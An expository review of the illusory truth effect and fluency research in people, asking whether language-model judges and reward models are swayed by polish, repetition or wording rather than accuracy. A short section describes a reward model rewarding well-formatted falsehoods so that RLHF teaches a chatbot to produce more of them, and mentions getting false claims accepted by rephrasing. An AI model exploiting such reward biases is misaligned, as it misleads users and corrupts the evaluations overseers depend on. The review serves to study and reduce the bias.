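# Fluency and presentation effects on truth judgments by language models and reward models

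## Truth ratings, fluency and the models that judge text

Fluency and presentation effects occur when the way a statement is presented, rather than any new evidence, changes how true it seems. Psychologists have documented them in people since the 1970s. The best known is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more true if they have encountered it before. Language models now judge text too, by rating claims, grading answers and scoring the output of other models. Researchers have begun to ask whether language models make similar errors.

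For *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) wrote a set of trivia statements that both people and GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, could rate from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). One was "The Philippines has a tricameral legislature", which is false because the Philippine Congress has two chambers. Few readers outside the country will know that for certain, so something other than knowledge can influence their ratings.

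Suppose a person rates the statement 3 when it is printed in faint grey, but would have rated it 4 in black type or after reading it once before. Nothing about the legislature has changed, so the extra point is an error. A language model makes the same kind of error if its rating rises from 3 to 4 when the prompt puts the statement in bold, phrases it more smoothly, or has already included it in an unrelated task.

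A reward model gives a numerical score to a whole answer to a question, rather than to a statement by itself. Suppose a user asks how many chambers the Philippine legislature has. One answer says there are three, in four confident paragraphs with a heading and key phrases in bold. Another says in one line that there are two. The reward model makes an error if it scores the first answer higher. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) illustrates the problem with a similar pair of answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. A long, well-formatted answer credits an invented "autumn hormone", while a short, plain one correctly describes the fading of chlorophyll.

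A reward model's score is supposed to reflect overall quality, and a reader may reasonably like headings, so a bonus for the tidier of two correct answers could be fair. The bonus becomes a problem when it makes up for a false claim. Similarly, repetition is evidence that people can use in rating a claim's truth when it comes from several independent experts, but not when an experimenter repeats the claim for no reason.

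### Ease of seeing and ease of understanding

Processing fluency is how easy it is to perceive, understand or recall a piece of information. The review *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz et al., 2021) sorts the sources of fluency by the stage of processing they affect. Perceptual fluency comes from the physical form of a message. It increases with strong contrast between letters and background, a readable typeface, legible handwriting, a clear recording, a familiar accent or a longer look. Conceptual fluency comes from the meaning of a message. It increases when the message is simple and coherent, fits its context or combines words that often occur together. Fluency also depends on the reader. Colour vision affects how much contrast a reader sees, native language affects which names are easy to pronounce, and lack of sleep slows processing in general.

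Text can be easy to process because it is easy to understand or because it is easy to see. The two kinds of ease feel much alike, and people notice the ease more readily than its source, so Schwarz et al. speak of processing fluency without separating them. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) doubt that the two are interchangeable. They hypothesize that people rely on whichever kind seems relevant to the question, so ease of understanding should matter more for judgments of truth, and ease of seeing more for judgments of beauty.

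Testing that idea requires separating the two forms of fluency, which is difficult because a sentence repeated word for word becomes easier both to see and to understand. Vogel and colleagues used paraphrases, pairing "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" with "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". This repeats the content but changes most of the wording and syntax. An experimenter can give the same pair to a language model. Print contrast is harder to adapt, since a model that receives text as characters gets no information about how dark the print is.

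### Saying "true" too often, or to the wrong statements

A presentation feature is anything about a text that can change while the facts stay fixed, such as length, bold type or tone. If such a feature leads a rater to accept more false statements, the rater may have become readier to answer "true" to everything, a general readiness that psychologists call response bias. Alternatively, it may have lost some discrimination, which is the ability to rate true statements higher than false ones.

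Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, make the same distinction using the terms "acceptance threshold" and "truth sensitivity". The terms come from signal detection theory, a framework that sorts yes-or-no judgments by outcome. Answering "true" to a true statement is a hit, and answering "true" to a false one is a false alarm. An invented example with 50 true and 50 false statements shows how a change in threshold differs from a change in sensitivity when a study counts both hits and false alarms.

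| Rater | "True" answers to the 50 true statements | "True" answers to the 50 false statements | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| With more bias toward "true" | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| With less discrimination | 25 | 15 | 60 |

False alarms rise in both lower rows, so a study that used only false statements could not tell bias from lost discrimination. Overall accuracy would not reveal the bias either, because the ten extra hits offset the ten extra false alarms. The distinction also matters when choosing an intervention. Hubeny and colleagues point out that sharpening truth sensitivity may help people who cannot tell true from false but do little for people who accept nearly everything.

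Presentation bias can lead to poor discrimination between true and false statements when the false ones are better presented. Suppose that bold type adds one point to any statement's rating. If every statement is in bold, their order doesn't change. If only the false ones are, a false statement that would have been rated 3 ties with a true one rated 4. Similarly, when a reward model compares a polished wrong answer with a plain right one, a small bonus for polish can reverse their ranking, even though it would do no harm if both answers received it.

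### Token probabilities and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 respectively.

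To write text, a language model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and calculates the probabilities for the next token. If it always picks the most probable token, the same prompt produces the same output every time. If it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the output can vary between runs, including any truth rating it gives.

A language model can rate a claim's truth by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin explain how to classify sentiment this way, by following a sentence with a request for its sentiment and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable continuation. An experimenter can likewise ask for a truth rating after the claim about the Philippine legislature and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false", or of the digits 1 to 6.

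The probability a language model assigns to the answer "true" is separate from the probability it assigns to the claim's own words. The wording of a popular myth may be very predictable because people have written it so often, yet the model may still put most of its probability on "false" when a user asks about it. A fluency error in a language model might mean that the predictability of a claim's wording affects the model's verdict.

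Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text *W* of *N* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*N, the formula is:

perplexity(*W*) = P(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*N)^(−1/*N*)

The probability inside the brackets is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token, given the ones before it. This product shrinks as any text gets longer, so the exponent corrects for length.

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with only three words, red, green and blue, and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text, equivalent to three equally likely options at every step. Another model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other words 0.1 each. It assigns the text a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04096, so its perplexity is 0.04096^(−1/5), or about 1.89. This is lower because the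 second model gives the text a higher probability.

Engineers mostly use perplexity to compare models on the same text, whereas a study of fluency would compare several wordings under one model. (Perplexities from different models are only comparable if the models share a vocabulary.) Jurafsky and Martin also warn that a sentence from the training data gets an artificially high probability, and therefore a low perplexity. Engineers treat this as contamination of the test, but for research on repetition it is one way a model can have had prior exposure to a sentence. The perplexity formula does not include truth, so a low perplexity by itself does not indicate whether a sentence is correct.

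### Judges that answer in words, and models that return a number

A language model judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare texts, and it gives its verdict in words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. The judge sees a user's question and two answers. The prompt tells it to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain itself briefly, and then choose one answer or declare a tie. Accuracy is only one of the six listed factors, so the verdict is not the same as a truth rating. The prompt also tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, which its writers evidently expected to affect the verdict.

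A reward model usually also starts as a language model, but its developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. The reward model outputs only this number, without an explanation, and normally takes no instruction that could be reworded. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical reward model, which began as Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and was trained on pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. The developers treat its score as a proxy for response quality.

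Pairs are the usual training material because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark. The step from pairs to scores relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. During training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair, and the formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability that people would choose the answer they chose. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is about 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and about 1.31 if it trails by one point. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, which raises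 the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 4 cannot mean "accurate", or even "good", without another answer to compare it with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends testing reward models on new pairs of answers and on the behaviour they lead to, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

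The same formula can rank a fixed set of competitors. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses it for software agents, fitting one score to each of several attempts at a task from comparisons between them. A reward model has a harder job because, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), its training comparisons are extremely sparse and it must predict scores for answers that nobody has compared. To do this, it has to rely on features those answers share with the ones in its training data.

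Those features may not be the ones its developers intended. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the score as representing whatever aspects of a response the annotators used. If annotators liked bold type, or if bold type was just more common in the better answers, a model can lower its penalty by giving bold type a higher score. The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish this from a preference for accuracy. A reward model could therefore in principle learn a human fluency effect without having anything like fluency itself.

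### Where an error would go

Several chat benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, use language models as judges. A judge that favoured polish would rank models with polished answers higher, whether or not those answers were right. People also ask language models directly whether a claim is true. If a model's verdict depends on the wording, someone could get a false claim accepted by rephrasing it.

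Training could spread the error furthest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely over many rounds. If well-formatted falsehoods score highly, the language model learns to produce more of them. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes reward models as converting human or AI preferences into scores, so a mistake by a language model judge can enter a reward model's training data and then the next chatbot's answers.

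## How repetition changes what people believe

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) reported the first experiment on the illusory truth effect. The researchers gave participants lists of 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects. Most college students were unlikely to know whether the statements were true. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) quotes two of them: "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because the capybara is a rodent.

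Participants read three lists of statements, two weeks apart, and rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false. Some statements appeared on all three lists, and the others appeared only once. Ratings of the repeated statements moved toward "true", whether or not the statements were true. Ratings of the unrepeated statements did not change, so participants had not simply become more willing to rate any statement as true.

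Of the two errors described earlier, this looks more like bias than lost discrimination, because repetition increased belief in true and false statements alike. But the bias applies only to statements people have encountered before, so repeating only the false ones can still make them seem as true as the true ones, just as bold type could.

Most later experiments separate the two encounters into an exposure phase and a test phase. In the exposure phase, participants read statements while doing a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, they rate the truth of the same statements mixed with new ones. Researchers avoid asking about truth in the exposure phase partly because doing so tends to weaken the effect of repetition.

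### How large the effect is

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two ways of measuring how repetition affects truth ratings. The within-items criterion compares a statement's rating at the second encounter with its rating at the first, and the between-items criterion compares the ratings of repeated and new statements in the test phase. Suppose people rate a statement 3.5 at first and 3.8 two weeks later, when they rate similar new statements 3.4. The effect is 0.3 points by the first criterion and 0.4 by the second. Across the 51 studies in the paper, published up to 2006, the average effect was 0.39 standard deviations within items and 0.53 between items.

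*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger analysis, covering 182 studies, 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. It uses only the between-items criterion. After correcting for small-study effects, Ye and colleagues estimate the effect at *g* = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

The measure *g* expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that studies with different rating scales can be pooled:

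*d* = (mean rating of repeated statements − mean rating of new statements) / standard deviation

*g* = *d* × (1 − 3 / (4(*n* − 1) − 1))

Here *n* is the number of participants. Small samples tend to exaggerate *d*, so the second line multiplies it by 0.96 for 20 participants and by almost 1 for 200. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.37 means that the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, this is a difference of about half a point.

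The correction for small-study effects addresses selective publication. Small studies give imprecise results, and if researchers and journals mostly publish significant findings, the small studies that get published will be the ones that happened to overestimate the effect. Ye and colleagues checked for this with a funnel plot, which shows each effect size against its precision. Without selective publication, the imprecise results should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, but most of them were large enough to be significant. Egger's regression test, a statistical check for the same asymmetry, confirmed the pattern. In an earlier review, 96% of the studies reported significant results, which also suggested selective publication.

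Ye and colleagues therefore used a regression method called PEESE, which relates the size of each effect to its sampling error and estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. They caution that the method is less accurate when studies differ a lot, as these do. Many standard deviations and correlations were also missing, and the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they filled them in. An effect remains under all these assumptions, but 0.37 is not precise to the second decimal place. Unlike the earlier estimate of 0.53, it includes the correction, and it covers a wider range of materials, so the drop does not show that people have become harder to fool since 2006.

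Results vary far more across and within studies than sampling error would produce. Ye and colleagues attribute 55% of the total variance to differences between studies and another 30% to differences among results within the same study. The underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect, so a new experiment could easily find nothing, or twice the average. Some of this variation arises because the analysis includes experiments that marked statements as false when participants first encountered them, which can reverse the effect.

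The effect also varied with the type of material, from 0.41 for standard statements, mostly trivia, to 0.17 for news headlines. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers often choose headlines because they are relevant to misinformation rather than because they are hard to judge, and that the look of a social media post may make readers more cautious. The headline estimate is based on 43 effect sizes, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.34, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to the figure for standard statements.

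The gain from repetition was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. This is consistent with the 1977 result and gives no sign that repetition favours falsehoods over truths.

### More repetitions and longer delays

Hassan and Barber tested whether people's belief in a statement keeps growing as they see it more often. They used only true trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy. In the first experiment, 51 people rated how interesting the statements were, seeing each one between one and nine times. A week later, they rated the truth of 50 statements they had seen and 50 new ones, from 1 ("not truthful") to 6 ("very truthful"). In the second experiment, 57 people saw statements up to 27 times.

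| Showings in the first session | Mean truth rating, experiment 1 | Mean truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

Seeing a statement once before rating it raised its truth rating by 0.51 points in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second. The next eight showings together added less than the first one did in both experiments, and going from nine to 27 showings added only 0.09. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, with each extra showing adding less than the one before. For each participant, they correlated truth ratings with the number of showings and with its logarithm. The correlation with the logarithm was higher on average, at 0.52 against 0.46 in the first experiment and 0.56 against 0.47 in the second.

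That comparison is stronger evidence against a straight line than for a logarithmic curve. A logarithm never stops rising, but the ratings in the table barely move after nine showings, so a curve that levels off completely might fit just as well. With either curve, most of the effect comes from having seen a statement at all, so an experiment limited to one repetition loses little of it.

The effect of delay is less settled. Dechêne and colleagues found almost none, with between-items averages of 0.48 when the test came within a day, 0.43 within a week and 0.48 after longer delays. But these figures mostly compare different studies, with different participants, statements and tasks. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested the same people at four delays. Their study was a Registered Report, so a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data.

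A separate group first rated 240 trivia statements, and the study used the 128 whose average ratings were closest to the middle of a seven-point scale. Participants then sorted 64 of these into topics such as geography or sports. In each test they rated 16 of the statements they had sorted and 16 new ones, and no statement appeared in more than one test. The analysis included 567 people from the United Kingdom.

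| Time of test | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| After one day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| After one week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| After one month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

Ratings of repeated statements fell towards those of new statements, which stayed level. After a month, a fifth of the original effect remained. Across all four tests, 85% of participants gave repeated statements higher average truth ratings than new ones, so the result does not come from a gullible minority.

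Ye and colleagues' larger set of studies shows no such steady decline. Their averages were 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 within a day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. Henderson and colleagues have better evidence for trivia, because only the delay changed between their tests. Differences between studies can easily hide a decline of this size. For example, Hassan and Barber found a difference of 0.51 on a six-point scale one week after a single showing, nearly twice what Henderson and colleagues found at the same delay on a seven-point scale.

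### Does repetition work on absurd claims?

Nearly all these experiments use statements that participants cannot easily judge as true or false. Dechêne and colleagues considered this a requirement because they expected people who know whether a statement is true to rely on that knowledge rather than on how easily they process the statement. Later experiments found that repetition had an effect even on statements that contradict common knowledge, but not on absurd ones. The title of Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, refers to a statement that did not become more credible with repetition in an earlier study.

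The opposing view is that repetition raises belief in every statement, but the measurement hides the increase at the extremes. Suppose people's sense of how true a statement is follows a bell curve, and they answer "true" when it passes a threshold. Suppose repetition shifts the curve up by 0.2 standard deviations for every statement. Repetition would then raise acceptance from 50% to 58% for one statement, but only from 2.3% to 3.6% for a less plausible one. The shift in belief is the same for both, but an ordinary experiment would probably detect only the first change.

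Lacassagne and colleagues looked for the hidden increase with a stronger treatment and a finer scale. They used 16 statements that at most a fifth of people in earlier research had accepted, such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs". Their 232 participants saw half of the statements five times, then rated all 16 from −50 ("definitely false") to +50 ("definitely true"). New statements averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2. The difference was statistically significant (*d* = 0.28) but only 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and participants still firmly rejected both kinds of statement.

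Participants also varied a good deal around the average. Only 53% rated the repeated statements as truer, while 19% showed no difference and 28% rated them as less true. Lacassagne and colleagues report that the reversal in the last group was significantly different from zero. This is weak evidence that repetition makes some people more sceptical, because a group selected for negative scores must have a negative average. With eight statements in each condition, chance alone would produce some reversals.

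Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, tested more directly whether repetition shifts belief equally for all statements. They compared a mathematical model of true-or-false answers that assumes this constant shift with three others, in which the shift is larger for plausible statements, for implausible ones or for those in between. An earlier analysis of 80 statements had favoured the constant shift because the observed effect peaked near the middle of the plausibility range. Aktepe and Heck showed that this test could not reliably distinguish a constant shift from one that peaks for in-between statements.

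They then fitted all four models to the answers from that experiment and from a second one. The evidence favoured the constant-shift model over its closest competitor by a factor of 56 in the first dataset and by more than 100 in the second. They estimated the shift at about 0.14 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.32 in the other.

However, the result depends on how the model converts belief into answers. Aktepe and Heck used the probit, a conversion based on the bell curve. They point out that a shift that is constant on the probit scale becomes larger at both extremes under the logit, a very similar conversion. The claim that repetition affects all statements equally is therefore about belief measured on the probit scale. Repetition raises the percentage of people who answer "true" clearly less for absurd statements.

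In an earlier study, repetition raised belief in trivia about four times as much as belief in conspiracy theories. People may resist conspiracy theories in particular, or the effect may have been smaller because the conspiracy theories started out less plausible. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) tested these explanations by pairing 36 conspiracy theories with 36 false trivia statements that people had found equally believable. For example, it paired a claim about mind-control devices in vaccines with "A hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land".

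On a six-point scale, one earlier exposure raised ratings of the conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 and of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. Bowes and Fazio had predicted that the two increases would not differ, and in their main test the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.061). A second analysis, of the individual ratings, found a slightly larger effect for trivia (*p* = 0.044). Matching for plausibility thus removed most of the fourfold gap, but a small one may remain.

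Repetition can raise belief in a claim that almost everyone rejects, so the effect doesn't require an ambiguous claim. But nobody has shown that a few repetitions will make people accept such a claim, so statements that seem neither clearly true nor clearly false are a better starting point when testing for the effect in a new kind of rater.

### Liking, persuasion and agreement between sources

Besides the illusory truth effect, repetition can change ratings through the mere exposure effect, in which people like something more, or rate it more favourably in other ways, after encountering it before. This also happens with things that cannot be true or false, such as unfamiliar shapes. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which liking rose until about 62 exposures and then declined. Their own experiments stopped at 27 exposures, so they could not test for a similar decline in truth ratings.

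Advertising makes it hard to separate repetition's effect on belief from its effect on liking. Someone who has heard ten times that a toothpaste whitens teeth may rate the claim as truer because it has become more believable or because they have grown fond of the brand, and a truth rating alone cannot distinguish the two. Asking whether the claim is fake helps, since fondness for a claim should make people less inclined to say yes. Yet a 2020 paper by Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, which Ye and colleagues cite, found that repetition increases both the perceived truth and the perceived fakeness of information. Neither liking nor a simple increase in believability explains that result well. Part of the effect may depend on which quality people are asked to judge.

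In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed people claims that went against their views, without giving reasons to believe them. Participants who accepted climate science read each claim once, for eight seconds, and rated its truth about 15 minutes later. Repetition raised the truth ratings of claims typical of climate sceptics by about half a point on a six-point scale in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. Claims in line with climate science gained a similar amount, and participants still rated them as truer overall. "Definitely true" was at the low end of the scale, so a habit of giving familiar things higher numbers cannot explain the increase.

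Repeating a claim within an argument can both increase and decrease belief in it. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. According to the researchers' statistical model, repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them. They trusted the speaker less, which lowered their belief in the claim. Because these effects oppose each other, an experiment that measured only the final rating could find no effect of repetition.

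Agreement among independent sources is a different case, because it is a good reason to believe something. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each of several sources is right 70% of the time. If one source asserts the claim, its probability rises to 70%. A second independent source raises it to 84%, and a third to 93%. If the first source repeats the claim three times, the probability should stay at 70%. The gains from independent sources shrink with each addition, much like those in Hassan and Barber's table, so we cannot tell from the shape of the curve whether people are responding to evidence or to repetition alone.

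People often cannot tell how many independent sources they have. Three newspapers may print the same claim because all three copied it from one news agency, and a reader who treats them as independent is mistaken about the sources, not about the value of agreement. Similarly, a participant in an experiment might remember a statement but forget having read it in the exposure phase, and conclude that it came from somewhere else. Henderson and colleagues note that if this were the main cause, the effect should grow over time as people forget where they read the statements. In their experiment, it shrank at every delay.

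## Why easy processing is taken as a sign of truth

Henderson and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that people believe repeated statements mainly because they mistake the repetition for a second, independent source. The more common explanation, the fluency account, has four premises: repetition makes a statement easier to process, people notice this ease, they attribute it to the statement rather than to having read it before, and they have learned that statements that are easy to process tend to be true. Any of these premises could be false even if the others are true, and some have more support than others.

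### From repetition to belief

The best-supported premise is that repetition eases processing. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes experiments in which words slowly emerged from behind a visual mask, and people identified them sooner if they had seen them before. In *The face of illusory truth* (Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues, 2025), 75 students judged new and repeated trivia statements ten minutes and then a week after the first reading. They judged repeated statements faster, but this advantage and the effect of repetition on belief both shrank after a week.

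A fast answer doesn't have to come from easy reading, though, because someone might read at the usual speed but be quicker to say "true". *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (Stump, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a limit for "true" or "false". Repetition shortened the time spent outside the decision, made the evidence build up faster and created a bias toward "true". In a further experiment, 81 people read a question and then judged a one-word answer, so the researchers could time the reading separately. Participants read repeated questions faster, but the bias toward "true" remained when the model used only the time they took to judge the answer. Repetition therefore makes reading easier, but that may not be the only reason people judge repeated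 statements to be true.

Some of the evidence that people notice how easily they process a statement comes from recordings of their facial muscles. In the 2025 experiment, electrodes recorded the muscles used to frown, raise the eyebrows and smile. The frown and forehead muscles relaxed when a statement was repeated, and judgments were slower when the frown muscle was tenser. But the frown muscle responds to mental effort as well as to mood, so its relaxation may show only that the statement was easier to process, not that people noticed the ease and used it in their judgment.

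In a memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams, which Reber and Unkelbach describe, people read real words, pronounceable nonwords such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS, and later tried to recognize which items they had seen. They processed real words fastest, but they most often mistook new items like HENSION for ones they had seen. If ease alone made items feel familiar, real words should have produced the most errors. Whittlesea and Williams concluded that people respond to ease they did not expect. Something similar may hold for truth, since Stump and colleagues cite an experiment in which repetition affected truth judgments only when the test mixed repeated and new statements.

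Researchers can test whether people mistake the source of the ease by offering them another explanation for it. In *Is it all about the feeling?*, Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021) falsely told one group that hidden pictures between the statements might affect their feelings. Repetition raised belief less in this group, which fits the idea that people normally take a pleasant feeling of ease as information about the statement. However, a warning about hidden influences could also make people more careful in general. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) reduced the effect just by telling participants about it and asking them to prevent it, so their result is ambiguous in the same way.

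### Teaching people that easy means false

If people have learned to link ease with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach (2007) tested this in three experiments in *Reversing the Truth Effect*. The first confirmed that statements seemed truer when their colour contrast made them easier to read. The second added a training phase with statements that people could easily judge, such as the true claim that a day has 24 hours and the false claim that aluminium is heavier than gold. The easy-to-read training statements were all true for some participants and all false for others. Everyone then judged obscure statements in strong or weak contrast. Participants who had learned that easy-to-read statements were false judged the hard-to-read ones true more often.

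The third experiment again used contrast for training but used repetition for the test. People who had learned to link readable print with falsehood judged repeated statements as less true. This suggests that people treat ease of processing as one signal, whatever produces it.

Later experiments cast doubt on the carry-over from contrast to repetition. When researchers varied the two independently, people who had learned to distrust easy-to-read print did not come to distrust repeated statements. Teaching people to distrust repetition directly was also harder than teaching them to distrust readable print. And although a short training phase can change people's tendency to believe easy statements, this does not show that they acquired the tendency by noticing how often such statements were true.

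The learning explanation also requires true information to feel easier to process in everyday life. In another set of experiments, people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, but found no difference when they did not know which statements were true. Ease therefore depended on belief rather than truth, and a person with many false beliefs would presumably find those easy to read as well.

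The idea that repetition is a learned cue helps explain why it can make information seem both truer and more fake. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020) argue in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* that people interpret repetition according to what it tends to indicate in the context.

### Familiarity, coherence and automatic belief

Begg and colleagues proposed in 1992 that belief depends on two kinds of memory: a feeling that a statement is familiar and a recollection of where it came from. As Reber and Unkelbach describe the experiment, participants heard half the statements from a man and half from a woman, and learned that one of them was always wrong. Later, they judged statements from the unreliable source as true more often than they did new statements. Participants who forgot the source lost their reason to reject a statement but still found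 it familiar.

Familiarity is hard to separate from fluency, because a feeling of familiarity may be how people interpret unexpected ease. Recollection is easier to separate, and Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, modelled it as a controlled process alongside an automatic gain in fluency. The source-memory account also makes a distinctive prediction about warnings. If people forget that a source was unreliable before its statement stops feeling familiar, the statement should become more credible for a while after they hear it.

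Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, summarize a simpler proposal by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, that people at first believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. On this view, repetition makes a claim seem truer because the first reading already left a belief behind, so the second reading doesn't need to feel easy.

*A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* (Unkelbach and Rom, 2017) proposes that people judge a statement by the references it has in memory and by how well those references fit together. Someone who reads that the Philippines has a tricameral legislature forms links between the country, its legislature and the number three. At the next reading, those links already exist and agree with the statement, so the statement seems true. Because the theory requires stored links but no feeling of ease, it is easier to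 apply to a language model.

The accounts differ on what happens when someone reads a statement and later reads its contradiction. Someone who has read that the Philippine legislature has three chambers should find a later claim that it has two easier to process, because they have just thought about the same topic. The second claim should gain credibility if only ease or familiarity matters, but lose credibility if the first claim left behind a belief or a set of links that conflicts with it.

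According to Mikell and Powell, the 89 participants in Unkelbach and Rom's third experiment responded faster to contradictions of earlier statements than to new statements, but rated the contradictions as less true. Participants believed the easier statements less, so ease alone cannot explain the result. However, they had received no warning that the original statements might be false, and could reasonably have believed them.

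Mikell and Powell therefore made clear that the statements could be false, and used more distant implications. For example, one premise was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. The true test statement was that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. To see the conflict, a reader has to infer that Columbia had astronauts on board and that they died. Across three experiments with 1,020 people, reading a premise affected ratings of statements that followed from it or conflicted with it. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, also found that repeating statements raised belief in conclusions people could draw from them.

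These findings are consistent with both the referential theory and Gilbert's view. Absurd statements are harder to explain with the referential theory. Under that theory, links that clash with everything else a person knows should not make a claim more credible, yet Lacassagne and colleagues found a small gain in credibility for such claims. Unlike either view, the fluency account explains why clear print alone would make a statement seem truer at first sight, although the evidence for an effect of print contrast is mixed. More than one process is probably involved, and a coherent set of links may itself help make a statement easy to process.

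### When ease is a good guide to truth

Begg and colleagues saw no logical reason for repetition to affect judgments of truth. Reber and Unkelbach disagree. They argue that relying on ease is justified if it leads to correct judgments more often than chance. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a statement is true when it feels easy:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

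This Bayesian argument for taking easy processing as a sign of truth covers only statements a person has encountered before. It depends on the assumption that an encounter makes true and false statements equally easy to process. P(easy | true) and P(easy | false) then cancel out in Bayes' theorem, so the probability that an easy statement is true equals the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. If that share is above one half, an easy statement is more likely to be true than false.

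People do not accept every easy statement, so Reber and Unkelbach also calculate how often people would be right if they accepted only some. In an earlier experiment, 71 students accepted about 59% of the repeated statements, which Reber and Unkelbach round to 60%. If 90 of 100 repeated statements are true, people who accept 60% of them at random will accept 54 true ones and reject 4 false ones, so they will be right 58% of the time, which is better than guessing. If only 30 are true, they will accept 18 true ones and reject 28 false ones, so they will be right 46% of the time.

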